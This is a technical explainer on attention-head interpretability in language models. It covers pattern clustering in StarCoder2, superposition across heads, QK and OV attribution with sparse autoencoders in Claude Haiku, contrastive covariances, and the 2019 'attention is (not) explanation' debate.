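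Each image was a 256 × 256 attention pattern from a Java file. The researchers hid half of each image and trained the vision model to fill it in, using 72 million patterns. They first took the logarithm of the weights so that a few very large ones wouldn't dominate the training. Without this step, the reconstructions failed. A vision model trained on patterns from the 3-billion-parameter StarCoder2 also worked on patterns from the largest StarCoder2, though its error rose from 0.0071 to 0.0095.

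Katzy and colleagues then ran StarCoder2 on 11 tasks, such as choosing an operator or closing a bracket, with 10,000 inputs per task. For each head, they clustered similar attention patterns. Some clusters looked like known types, including diagonals and vertical stripes. Others contained squares with strong diagonals, which the researchers hadn't seen in earlier work. The squares didn't appear with random tokens as input, so they may reflect how the heads process real code.

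The cluster labels also helped predict whether StarCoder2's answer was right. For each task, the researchers trained a classifier using only the cluster that each head's pattern belonged to. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 70% across tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. It was highest for predicting the end of a line and no better than about 60% for identifiers and text strings.

Next, they switched off the heads that mattered most to the classifier and tested StarCoder2 on 1,000 predictions that had been right and 1,000 that had been wrong. In the best case, the largest model gained a net 271 correct predictions out of 2,000, or 13.6%. This would be smaller in normal use, because half of the test cases were chosen to be wrong. Suppose the change repaired 300 wrong answers and spoiled 29 right ones. At the same rates, a model that is normally right 80% of the time would gain only:

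$$0.2 \times 30\% - 0.8 \times 2.9\% \approx 3.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

Switching off too many of these heads destroyed performance. In the smallest model, this took 100 to 400 heads, depending on the task and how the researchers chose the heads. Every correct answer became wrong and no wrong answer became right, whereas removing random heads caused a gradual decline. The classifier therefore identified heads that matter without showing what they do. Katzy and colleagues recommend the method for choosing heads to study more closely.

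*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, a related project, places attention patterns and heads on a map, so a user who understands one head can look for similar ones. Both methods use only attention weights, so they don't account for what a head copies.

### Several behaviours in one head

The line-width head is the clearest case of one head with several unrelated behaviours, but there are others. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work on successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", and also help with acronyms, copying and finding larger numbers. It also cites an attempt to interpret the heads of GPT-2 that failed for more than 90% of them. Mixed behaviours are one possible reason, though the attempt could also have failed on heads with a single complicated behaviour.

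*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention (2026)*, a review, points out that removing a head with several behaviours disturbs all of them at once, so the experiment shows that the head matters but not which behaviour was responsible. The review also says that larger models appear to pack more behaviours into each head. However, Katzy and colleagues found that heads with many different patterns were more common in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smallest, but less common again in the largest. This doesn't refute the review's claim, since a cluster of similar patterns isn't the same as a behaviour, but it is a reason to be careful with it.

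Later layers can distinguish several behaviours in one head if the head writes a vector in a different direction for each, such as (1, 0) for years and (0, 1) for split words. A single feed-forward neuron can only write scaled versions of one vector, so if it responds to both, later layers need other neurons to distinguish them. Luger and colleagues make this comparison to show that a head can have several behaviours without sharing any of them with other heads. They haven't determined whether that is true of the line-width head.

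### One behaviour across several heads

The opposite possibility is attention superposition, where a model spreads its behaviours over several heads, and each head contains parts of more than one behaviour. Looking at such heads one at a time could be misleading even if every picture were accurate.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this by training a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each of the replacement's 100,000 features could move information using a weighted mixture of the layer's attention patterns. They compared it with a version in which each feature had to use a single head. To reach the same accuracy, the single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

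Jermyn and colleagues called this a moderate update towards superposition, which seems about right. The mixture version has more freedom, so it should fit at least as well whether or not the original model uses superposition. The unrelated links are stronger evidence because they suggest that following one head also picks up traces of its other behaviours.

He et al. replaced each 12-head attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small heads. At most 64 of these are active at a token, and each writes in only one direction. About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to a mixture of several original heads. For example, original heads 0 and 7 of layer 5 contribute almost equally to a small head that does induction for the word "you". In Llama-3.1-8B, the method found small heads that together identify a number in a sum. For "36+62=", one responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another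 to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 fits all three.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weights of a model instead of training a replacement for its layers. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

For any given input, the model should need only a few pieces and give nearly the same output whichever of the others an adversary removes. In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the pieces of the attention layers usually spanned several heads, including the pieces for attending to the previous token. The method doesn't favour pieces that stay within one head. The model is also tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over to larger ones.

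*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning (2025)* presents preliminary evidence of the same thing in a small model. The model's second-layer heads all gave the correct token about 0.8 of their attention on average, but their patterns on individual sequences could differ considerably, and their effects weren't simply additive.

Despite these results, Luger and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they had no confirmed example, in a real large language model, of a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head and becomes clear only when someone looks at several together. The "you" example does not meet this standard because both of its heads are recognisable induction heads. The statistical evidence makes it likely that models share behaviours between heads, but nobody has yet shown how much a researcher misses by studying heads one at a time.

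Smaller units can also split one rule into many. He et al. list separate units for induction on last names, on abbreviations and in Italian, although one rule, "attend to what followed last time and copy it", would cover all of them. Luger et al. attribute this to the restriction that each unit writes in only one direction, so a method has to divide any behaviour that copies many kinds of content. As a test case, they propose finding weights for three new heads, one for each behaviour of the line-width head, and checking whether together they reproduce the original head's output.

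## Explaining why a head attends to a token

An attention weight comes from the scores in its row, and each score is a single number that doesn't show which properties of the two tokens matched. A head might attend from "Aunt" to "Sally" because "Sally" is a name, because it follows an earlier "Aunt", or because it is nearby. QK attribution separates these possibilities by splitting the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each position.

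### From vectors to features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the residual stream vector at a position as a sum:

$$x = c + \sum_a f_a(x)\, d_a + e$$

Each $d_a$ is the direction of one feature, and the activation $f_a(x)$ measures how much of that feature the vector contains. The bias $c$ is the same for every vector, and the error $e$ is the part of $x$ that the SAE fails to reproduce. To calculate an activation, the SAE takes the dot product of $x$ with a second learned vector for the feature and replaces negative results with zero. Training penalises both large errors and active features, so only a few features are active at each token.

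The full set of features is called a dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the vector has entries. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-2 dictionary with 24,576 features for vectors of 768 entries. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers and found features for induction and for short-range and long-range context.

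The label that a person or a language model gives a feature, such as "name of an aunt or uncle", is itself a hypothesis.

### Splitting the score

The attention score is bilinear, which means that if either vector is a sum, the score is the sum of the scores for its parts. Write $M$ for $W_Q^T W_K / \sqrt{d_k}$. Substituting the SAE's sum at both positions gives:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^T M x_j = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(x_i)\, f_b(x_j)\, d_a^T M d_b + \text{bias terms} + \text{error terms}$$

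The bias terms that don't involve an error are:

$$\sum_a f_a(x_i)\, d_a^T M c \;+\; \sum_b f_b(x_j)\, c^T M d_b \;+\; c^T M c$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the same expansion to separate the effect of the model's weights from the effect of the text. The product $d_a^T M d_b$ depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every input, while the two activations depend on the text.

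If 100 features are active at each position, each side has 102 parts, including the bias and the error, so the score has 10,404 terms. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and print the labels of each term's two features side by side, so a person can read the largest ones.

In the three-token example, the query (1, 1, 1, 1) and the first key (1, 1, 1, 1) had a score of 2. Suppose the query is the sum of two features' contributions, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and the key is the sum of (1, 1, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 0, 2). The labels come from a real case below, but the numbers are invented.

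| | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Query: "Mary" | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Query: "name of an aunt or uncle" | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

We can also use the table to predict the effect of an intervention. Removing the second query feature should lower the first token's score from 2 to 1.5. The other two tokens' keys have a zero in the fourth entry, so their scores stay at 1 and 0, and the first token's weight should fall from 0.665 to 0.547.

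Some terms in the attention score have no effect on the attention weights. Leaving aside layer normalisation and position encoding, a query feature paired with the key-side bias adds the same amount to every token's score, so it cancels in the softmax. A query-side bias paired with a key feature raises the scores of only the tokens that have the feature, so the head tends to attend more to those tokens whatever the query.

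### What the head copies

The OV circuit has a matching account, which is simpler because only the attended position varies. Take a direction $u$ that stands for an output feature, such as "say 'Sally'". The head's contribution along $u$ is:

$$u^T h_i = \sum_j \sum_b A_{ij}\, f_b(x_j)\, u^T W_O W_V d_b + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term in OV attribution links a feature at the attended token to a feature in the output. OV attribution treats the attention weight $A_{ij}$ as fixed, while QK attribution explains the score used to compute it. The two can depend on different features. For example, a head could attend to the previous token because of its position but copy the information that it is an adjective.

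### The step that attribution graphs leave out

A head's attention to a token can be easy to explain even when the head contributes nothing to the model's answer. Kamath and colleagues used attribution graphs to find the heads worth explaining. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues had developed these graphs at Anthropic a few months earlier, in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Most nodes in an attribution graph are active features, and each edge shows how much one node adds to another.

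The edges add up only if the effects between features are linear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore replaced the feed-forward layers with a trained network of features. They also recorded the attention patterns on the prompt and held them fixed, as in the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head moved between two positions but not why it attended there. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 continues the test prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, so it explains only that the model predicted "Sally" because the word was already in the text. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this.

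Finding the heads behind an edge is hard because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two features. Suppose two features are four layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer. At each layer, information can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream. That gives 13 options per layer and 13⁴ = 28,561 routes, not counting the different positions the information could pass through.

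Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and no route can pass through two heads in a row. They then split the attention part of each edge into head loadings. For a source feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$, and a target feature $t$, the loading of head $h$ is:

$$a_s\, a_t\, (v_t^T W_O^h W_V^h v_s)\, A^h_{ts}$$

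If the activations are 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV product of 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than the 0.6 from a head with a weight of 0.3 and a product of 2. Head loadings therefore identify heads that an attention viewer might miss. However, edges through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

### Aunt Sally

A small set of heads carries most of the edge from "Sally" to the prediction. According to their QK attributions, these heads combine two kinds of match, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles.

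To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only inside the QK circuits of the chosen heads. Haiku stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted other typical names for an aunt instead. Since the chosen heads' value vectors still came from the unaltered text, the change must have started with where those heads attended. This is much better evidence than the list of feature pairs alone. The researchers had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when the altered ones stop attending. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

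An earlier step puts the information about "Aunt" on the word "Sally". In the textbook account of induction, a previous-token head does this. In Haiku, the attributions point to a match between "first name" features on "Sally" and features that respond to titles before names, such as "Aunt" and "Mr." Position presumably also matters, since "Sally" should attend to the nearer title if a text mentions both Uncle Bob and Aunt Sally, but Kamath and colleagues left the role of position open.

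When the aunt is called "Mary Sue", the second "Mary" attends to "Sue" for two reasons. Its "Mary" features match the "token after 'Mary'" features on "Sue", and the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on both tokens match each other. The cross terms are weak, unlike the −0.5 in the invented table. The query bias also favours names in general. Calling this head "an induction head" would be correct but would cover only the first match.

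### Opposites and correct answers

Haiku completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The earlier graph showed "small" features feeding into "large" features but didn't explain the reversal. Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to trace the edge between these features to a limited group of heads. The attributions included "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When they suppressed the "opposite" features there, Haiku began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

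*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studied the reverse case, from "large" to "small", in a model trained to use few attention links. Five query-key pairs in late layers accounted for 80% of the attribution between the "large" features and the prediction. The paper describes its results as agreeing with the Haiku study, although its "opposite" features, unlike that study's, acted on the keys rather than the queries.

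Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Heads attend to the tokens of option B because those tokens have "correct answer" features. This is partly due to the query bias, which makes these heads favour correct answers all the time. A query feature for answering multiple-choice questions strengthens the preference. They reduced the "correct answer" features on option B, in some runs also adding them to A or C, and report that the changes in Haiku's answer supported this account. They couldn't explain how Haiku works out that 1945 is correct, because SAE errors hid the inputs to the "correct answer" features.

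*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that this can't be the only mechanism, because a GPT-style model can't mark the correct option on the options' own tokens if they come before the question. The post also measured which heads directly affect the answer in Llama 3 models, and the results suggest that these models use a similar mechanism whether the question or the options come first. These findings are a good reason not to generalise from the steering result, though they don't contradict it, since it came from a different model and a question-first prompt.

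### Is a banana yellow?

Haiku answers "yes" to the claim that a banana is yellow and "no" to the claim that it is red. Two groups of heads attend from the colour word back to "banana". "Concordance" heads do so when the colour fits, and "discordance" heads when it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues had expected Haiku to recall the colour of a banana first and then compare the two colours, but they found no clear evidence of this.

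The pair "yellow" and "banana" adds to the concordance heads' scores and subtracts from the discordance heads' scores, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. The heads also differ in what they copy, with the concordance heads feeding a feature for plausible properties and the discordance heads feeding one for statements that don't fit together.

In the "yellow" prompt, the researchers changed only the query-side input to these heads, adding one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and Haiku's answer changed from yes to no. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse the answer. Changing "no" to "yes" through the concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing "yes" to "no" through the discordance heads, which may mean that several checks have to succeed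 before Haiku answers yes.

The same heads also help check sums. In "18+5=23", a feature at "23" for numbers five apart matches the "5". If the 5 is replaced with a 6, the signs reverse. Haiku seems to recognise that the numbers fit without first calculating 23, but two examples aren't enough to tell how many kinds of statement these heads can check.

### Rhymes and relevant answers

Luger and colleagues built QK and OV attribution into HeadVis, with a dictionary of 10 million features for Haiku. One induction head they examined attended from the end of "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hadn't appeared before, so the head wasn't matching a repeated word. The largest QK term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The largest OV term copied the line break. The head matches loosely but copies in the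 same way as a literal induction head, which neither the attention pattern nor the head's output alone would show.

The head that selects multiple-choice answers also has a wider role. Its strongest examples in ordinary text included dialogue between two speakers but no multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud in the PCA plots. In each example that Luger and colleagues examined, the keys had a feature for relevant content and the queries had one for being about to produce that content. The specific features differed between examples, and the query feature for multiple choice never appeared with the key feature for sentiment.

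To find out whether these were separate behaviours, they projected the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features with similar projections. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, even though these were almost at right angles to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. This can happen when a head reads only a small part of each vector. For example, the vectors (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.1, but a head that reads only the last entry gets the same value from both.

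Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single general behaviour. They are not fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and don't yet have a description of the behaviour precise enough to test.

### The odd one out

Another Haiku head attends between places, people and teams, but its examples made little sense at first. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for playing for. In sentences that Luger and colleagues wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did.

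They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all five were in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own, compared with 20% expected by chance. They call this behaviour same-set suppression.

With the average vectors subtracted, the head's query for a country had an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of that country's cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a positive similarity (+0.17), so the head's weights reverse the sign.

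The figure of +0.01 means that nothing in particular draws the head to the foreign city, which gets the most attention because the other cities' scores are pushed down. Suppose the head can attend only to five cities, and the foreign city has a score of 0 while the other four each have a score of −2. The foreign city then gets a weight of 0.65, and each of the others gets 0.09. QK attribution for the foreign city alone would have almost no score to explain.

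Real text was less tidy. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "a real laugh". The largest QK term paired an "Ivory Coast" feature at "Ivory" with a "Zambian" feature at "a". Luger and colleagues tested the link by replacing Ivory Coast with other places:

| Place in the passage | Attention to "a" |
| --- | --- |
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
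| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

One attention head reads Zambian features at the token "a", although the word itself has nothing to do with Zambia. The features come from an earlier token, "chikumbuso", which is the name of a Zambian nonprofit organisation. Luger and colleagues ranked all the heads by their attention from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found one in an earlier layer that writes the features at "a". Someone looking only at the tokens couldn't have guessed the connection, because the relevant content had moved to a different word.

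The suppression of Zambia and Lusaka fits the hypothesis well. The other countries fit less well. Their median of 0.27 is much closer to Zambia's 0.08 than to Ivory Coast's 0.87, so something besides being a different country must raise the attention from "Ivory". Luger and colleagues say that they have isolated only part of what the head does, and many of its other examples still don't fit clearly.

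### Why this token and not another

QK attribution explains one score, but a token's weight also depends on the competing scores. For any two tokens in a row, the softmax gives:

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{im}} = s_{ij} - s_{im}$$

A researcher can therefore explain why a head attends more to one token than to another by subtracting the second token's list of contributions from the first's. In the invented table, the "Mary" feature contributes 1.5 to the first token's score of 2, and the aunt feature contributes the other 0.5. The "Mary" feature also contributes 1.0 to the second token's score, while the aunt feature contributes nothing to it. The first token leads by 1, and each feature accounts for half of that lead. Someone who looked only at the first token would think that the "Mary" feature mattered three times as much as the aunt feature.

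Kamath and colleagues calculate contributions, including negative ones, at all positions, but a person still has to find the important ones. Luger and colleagues add that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by giving A a higher score. They don't know how common this is.

Friedman and colleagues look for such competition automatically. They describe each output feature of a GPT-2 head by rules about which input features must be present or absent. Under a skip-gram rule, a pair such as "If" and a later "then" activates the feature. An absence rule adds an exception. For example, one first-layer feature responds to "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" also appears. With "com" as the query, "twitter" has a higher attention score than "://" (0.097 against 0.079), so it takes attention away from "://" while contributing almost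 nothing to the output feature itself.

A dictionary of 24,576 features has about 604 million possible pairs, so Friedman and colleagues choose the 100 key features that most promote an output feature and the 100 best query features for each of those. They rank these 10,000 pairs by their weights or by how much changing each pair would affect the output. Around 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with random texts where it was inactive. Such a test rarely includes near misses, which would show whether a rule is too broad.

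Absence rules are common, though it's unclear how common. The paper's abstract reports them in over a quarter of first-layer features, and its introduction in over a third. A direct experiment is more convincing. When Friedman and colleagues added the distracting word to the start of a text one to four times, the feature's average activation fell further with each copy. Examples that activate a feature strongly are unlikely to reveal such a rule, because they usually lack the distracting word.

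They also found features that seem to count, including one that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. Their rules assume that only one feature at each token matters and that the same feature affects both the attention and the output, which won't hold for every head.

### Errors, positions and the choice of dictionary

The error terms can leave a large part of a score unexplained. If the features reproduce 90% of what the head reads at each position, feature pairs account for only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the score. The problem is worse on unusual text. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the prompt was a request for malware, disguised by scrambling its capitals and letters, and almost every node on the scrambled words was an error.

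Position encoding is another gap. Many models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^T R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The same pair of features can then contribute 1.5 at one distance and much less at another. A researcher can include the rotation for a particular pair of tokens, but each pair of features no longer has one fixed contribution. The researcher also has to approximate layer normalisation by treating the rescaling at each position as fixed.

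The explanation also depends on how the dictionary divides contexts among features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries tended to divide them more finely. One match in the model can therefore appear as dozens of small terms in the list, none of which looks important. Adding up related terms helps, but a person has to decide which ones belong together.

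### Finding the match without a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid SAEs by starting with a property that the researcher already suspects. They collect queries together with keys that match them on the property and keys that don't, and keep everything else the same as far as possible. The difference between the two averages isolates the match:

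$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^T \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^T \mid \text{no match}]$$

Suppose a query is $(z_1, z_2)$, where each entry is 1 or −1 at random. A matching key is $(z_1, w)$ and a non-matching key is $(-z_1, w)$, where $w$ is random and unrelated to the query. The average of $q k^T$ has 1 in its top left corner for matching keys and −1 for non-matching keys, with zeros everywhere else. The difference between these averages has a single non-zero entry, which shows that the head compares the first entries. In real heads, singular value decomposition of the difference finds the query and key directions involved and how many there are.

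Lee and colleagues first tried this on small attention heads they had trained to match two known properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions as long as the head had room for both properties. When there wasn't enough room, the head represented them in shared dimensions, and the method's counts were wrong.

Researchers studied heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out the items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list. One dimension was enough for each of five categories, which together gave a five-dimensional space. Swapping the parts of two tokens' keys that lie in this space moved much of the attention from one token to the other, far more than a swap in a random five-dimensional space. Some of the attention didn't move, so these heads must use other information too.

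They also gave Llama lists of objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held a given object, such as the jam. A head can find the box by the object's place in the list or by the word "jam". Place in the list occupied two or three dimensions, and the identity of the word nine or ten. Swapping keys in both spaces moved most of the attention to the wrong box, while random swaps had negligible effect.

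The two spaces also split each attention score into a part for order, a part for the word and a remainder. In one example, the split revealed mistakes that might not have been visible in the attention weights, including order contributing to the score for the wrong box. Where the spaces overlap, the shared part of the score counts towards whichever space the researcher removes first.

QK attribution can find unexpected matches, such as the one between "Ivory Coast" and a Zambian feature on "a". Contrastive covariances can't, because the researcher has to name the property in advance, but they need no trained dictionary and show how much remains unexplained. Their results also depend on which property the researcher chooses. In the small trained heads, the method treated a property with several dimensions as one unit, although the head had split it into independent parts.

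## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

QK attribution explains why a head attends to a token, but people often use attention weights to explain the model's output. They highlight the words with the largest weights and present them as the reason for that output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, or how closely it reflects the model's computation, from its plausibility, or how sensible it looks to a person. Highlighting "waste" in a hostile film review is plausible regardless of how the model produced its output. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether explanations based on attention weights are also faithful.

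### Two premises against attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that it usually isn't. They started from two premises about faithful attention weights:

1. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters.
2. Different weights should lead to a different prediction. If they don't, both sets have an equal claim to explain it.

They tested both on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main models used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, rather than a transformer. The LSTM produced one vector per word, a single attention step took a weighted average of these vectors, and an output layer turned the average into a prediction. The models had no parallel heads or further attention layers, so their attention weights affected the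 output much more directly than a transformer's do.

To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace measured each word's importance in two ways. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared each measure with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on 68.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings.

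| Task | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: leave-one-out | No recurrence: gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

(Ranges cover the two classes of a task.)

The agreement is much better in the model without recurrence, where the vector at a word depends on that word alone. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM weakens the agreement, because its vector at one word can contain information about every other word. Transformer vectors above the first layer also mix information from different words, so transformers probably have the same problem.

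The gradient and leave-one-out rankings generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. Long texts contain many irrelevant words, which could lower τ because they are ranked in arbitrary order, but this noise alone wouldn't explain the difference. Jain and Wallace don't claim that either gradients or leave-one-out measures a word's true importance.

To test the second premise, they kept the LSTM's vectors and changed only the weights. In one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste" and gave a score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). A very different set of weights, which emphasised "was", also gave 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006.

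For each text, they then searched for the attention weights that differed most from the model's own while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the difference was close to the maximum. The main exception was notes on patients with diabetes, where a few words determine the diagnosis and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

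### A reply in four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second experiment. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and altered them separately for each text. They hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights across a whole dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. The classifier reduces an IMDB review, which averages 179 tokens, to one number, so many weightings are bound to give the same result.

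Jain and Wallace had already conceded part of this, noting that the attention module might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights and that a prediction might have several valid explanations.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaces learned attention with equal weights and retrains the LSTM. If accuracy barely falls, the task doesn't need attention, and the attention weights can't be expected to explain much. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped two news tasks for this reason. On one, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

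The second test measures how much attention weights vary when the same model is trained from eight random starting points. They varied little on SST, a set of short film-review sentences, but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for those patients less striking.

In the third test, a simple network sees each word without its neighbours and combines the words using weights taken from elsewhere. If the LSTM's weights help this network, they must say something about which words are informative. The fourth trains an adversary, a complete LSTM that learns to match the original predictions while moving its attention weights as far away as possible:

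$$\mathcal{L} = \text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in weights}$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on different weights. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
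| Single-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Single-word network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Single-word network, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Single-word network, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped the single-word network more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights usually worked poorly, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that learned attention carries real information about which words matter.

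However, the IMDB adversary that guided the simple network to only 0.700 scored 0.905 itself, as good as the original LSTM, though its weights diverged from the original's by 0.615. A whole trained model can therefore reach the same accuracy with very different attention, which the detached weights had failed to show. The two scores also fit Jain and Wallace's suspicion about recurrence. The adversary could attend to an uninformative word because its LSTM had already moved information there from other words, which the single-word network could not access.

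The third test therefore checks whether the highlighted words are useful for the task, not whether the original LSTM used them. This makes it better evidence for the plausibility of the learned weights than for their faithfulness. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone using attention to find the one faithful explanation of a prediction.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* cites a third 2019 study, by Serrano and Smith, in which removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that the answer depends heavily on the task.

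### Different weights, same head output

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, moved the dispute to transformers with a mathematical argument. Suppose a head attends to three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Two quite different sets of weights give the same output:

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 3 = 2$$
$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3 = 2$$

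Since every later layer receives only the head's output, the model's final prediction is identical too. The two sets of weights differ by (0.2, −0.4, 0.2). These entries sum to zero, and multiplying them by the tokens' values and adding the results also gives zero. Adding any multiple of this difference to the weights therefore leaves the output at 2, as long as no weight becomes negative. The middle token's weight can be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 1 without changing the output.

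In a real head, an alternative row of weights must meet the same conditions. Write $a$ for the row, $T$ for the matrix whose rows are the value vectors after the output projection, and $\tilde a$ for the change:

$$\tilde a\, T = 0, \qquad \tilde a \cdot \mathbf{1} = 0, \qquad a + \tilde a \ge 0$$

If the values have $d_v$ entries, the first condition imposes at most $d_v$ equations and the second adds one more. A row over $n$ tokens therefore has at least $n - d_v - 1$ free directions. The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so a small enough step in any of those directions also satisfies the third condition.

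In BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, each value vector has 64 entries, so other attention weights that give the same head output are certain to exist only when the head can attend to at least 66 tokens. With 65 or fewer, the weights are unique unless some value vectors happen to be redundant. A viewer that shows one sentence at a time rarely reaches 66 tokens. With 4,096 tokens, the weights in a row can vary in at least 4,031 independent directions without changing the output.

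How far the weights can change without changing the output also depends on the weights themselves. With the row (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) and the same values of 1, 2 and 3, the weight on the first token can vary only between 0.975 and 0.9875, because no mixture of 2 and 3 averages to 1. A weight of 0.98 on the middle token could vary much more, since 1 and 3 average to 2.

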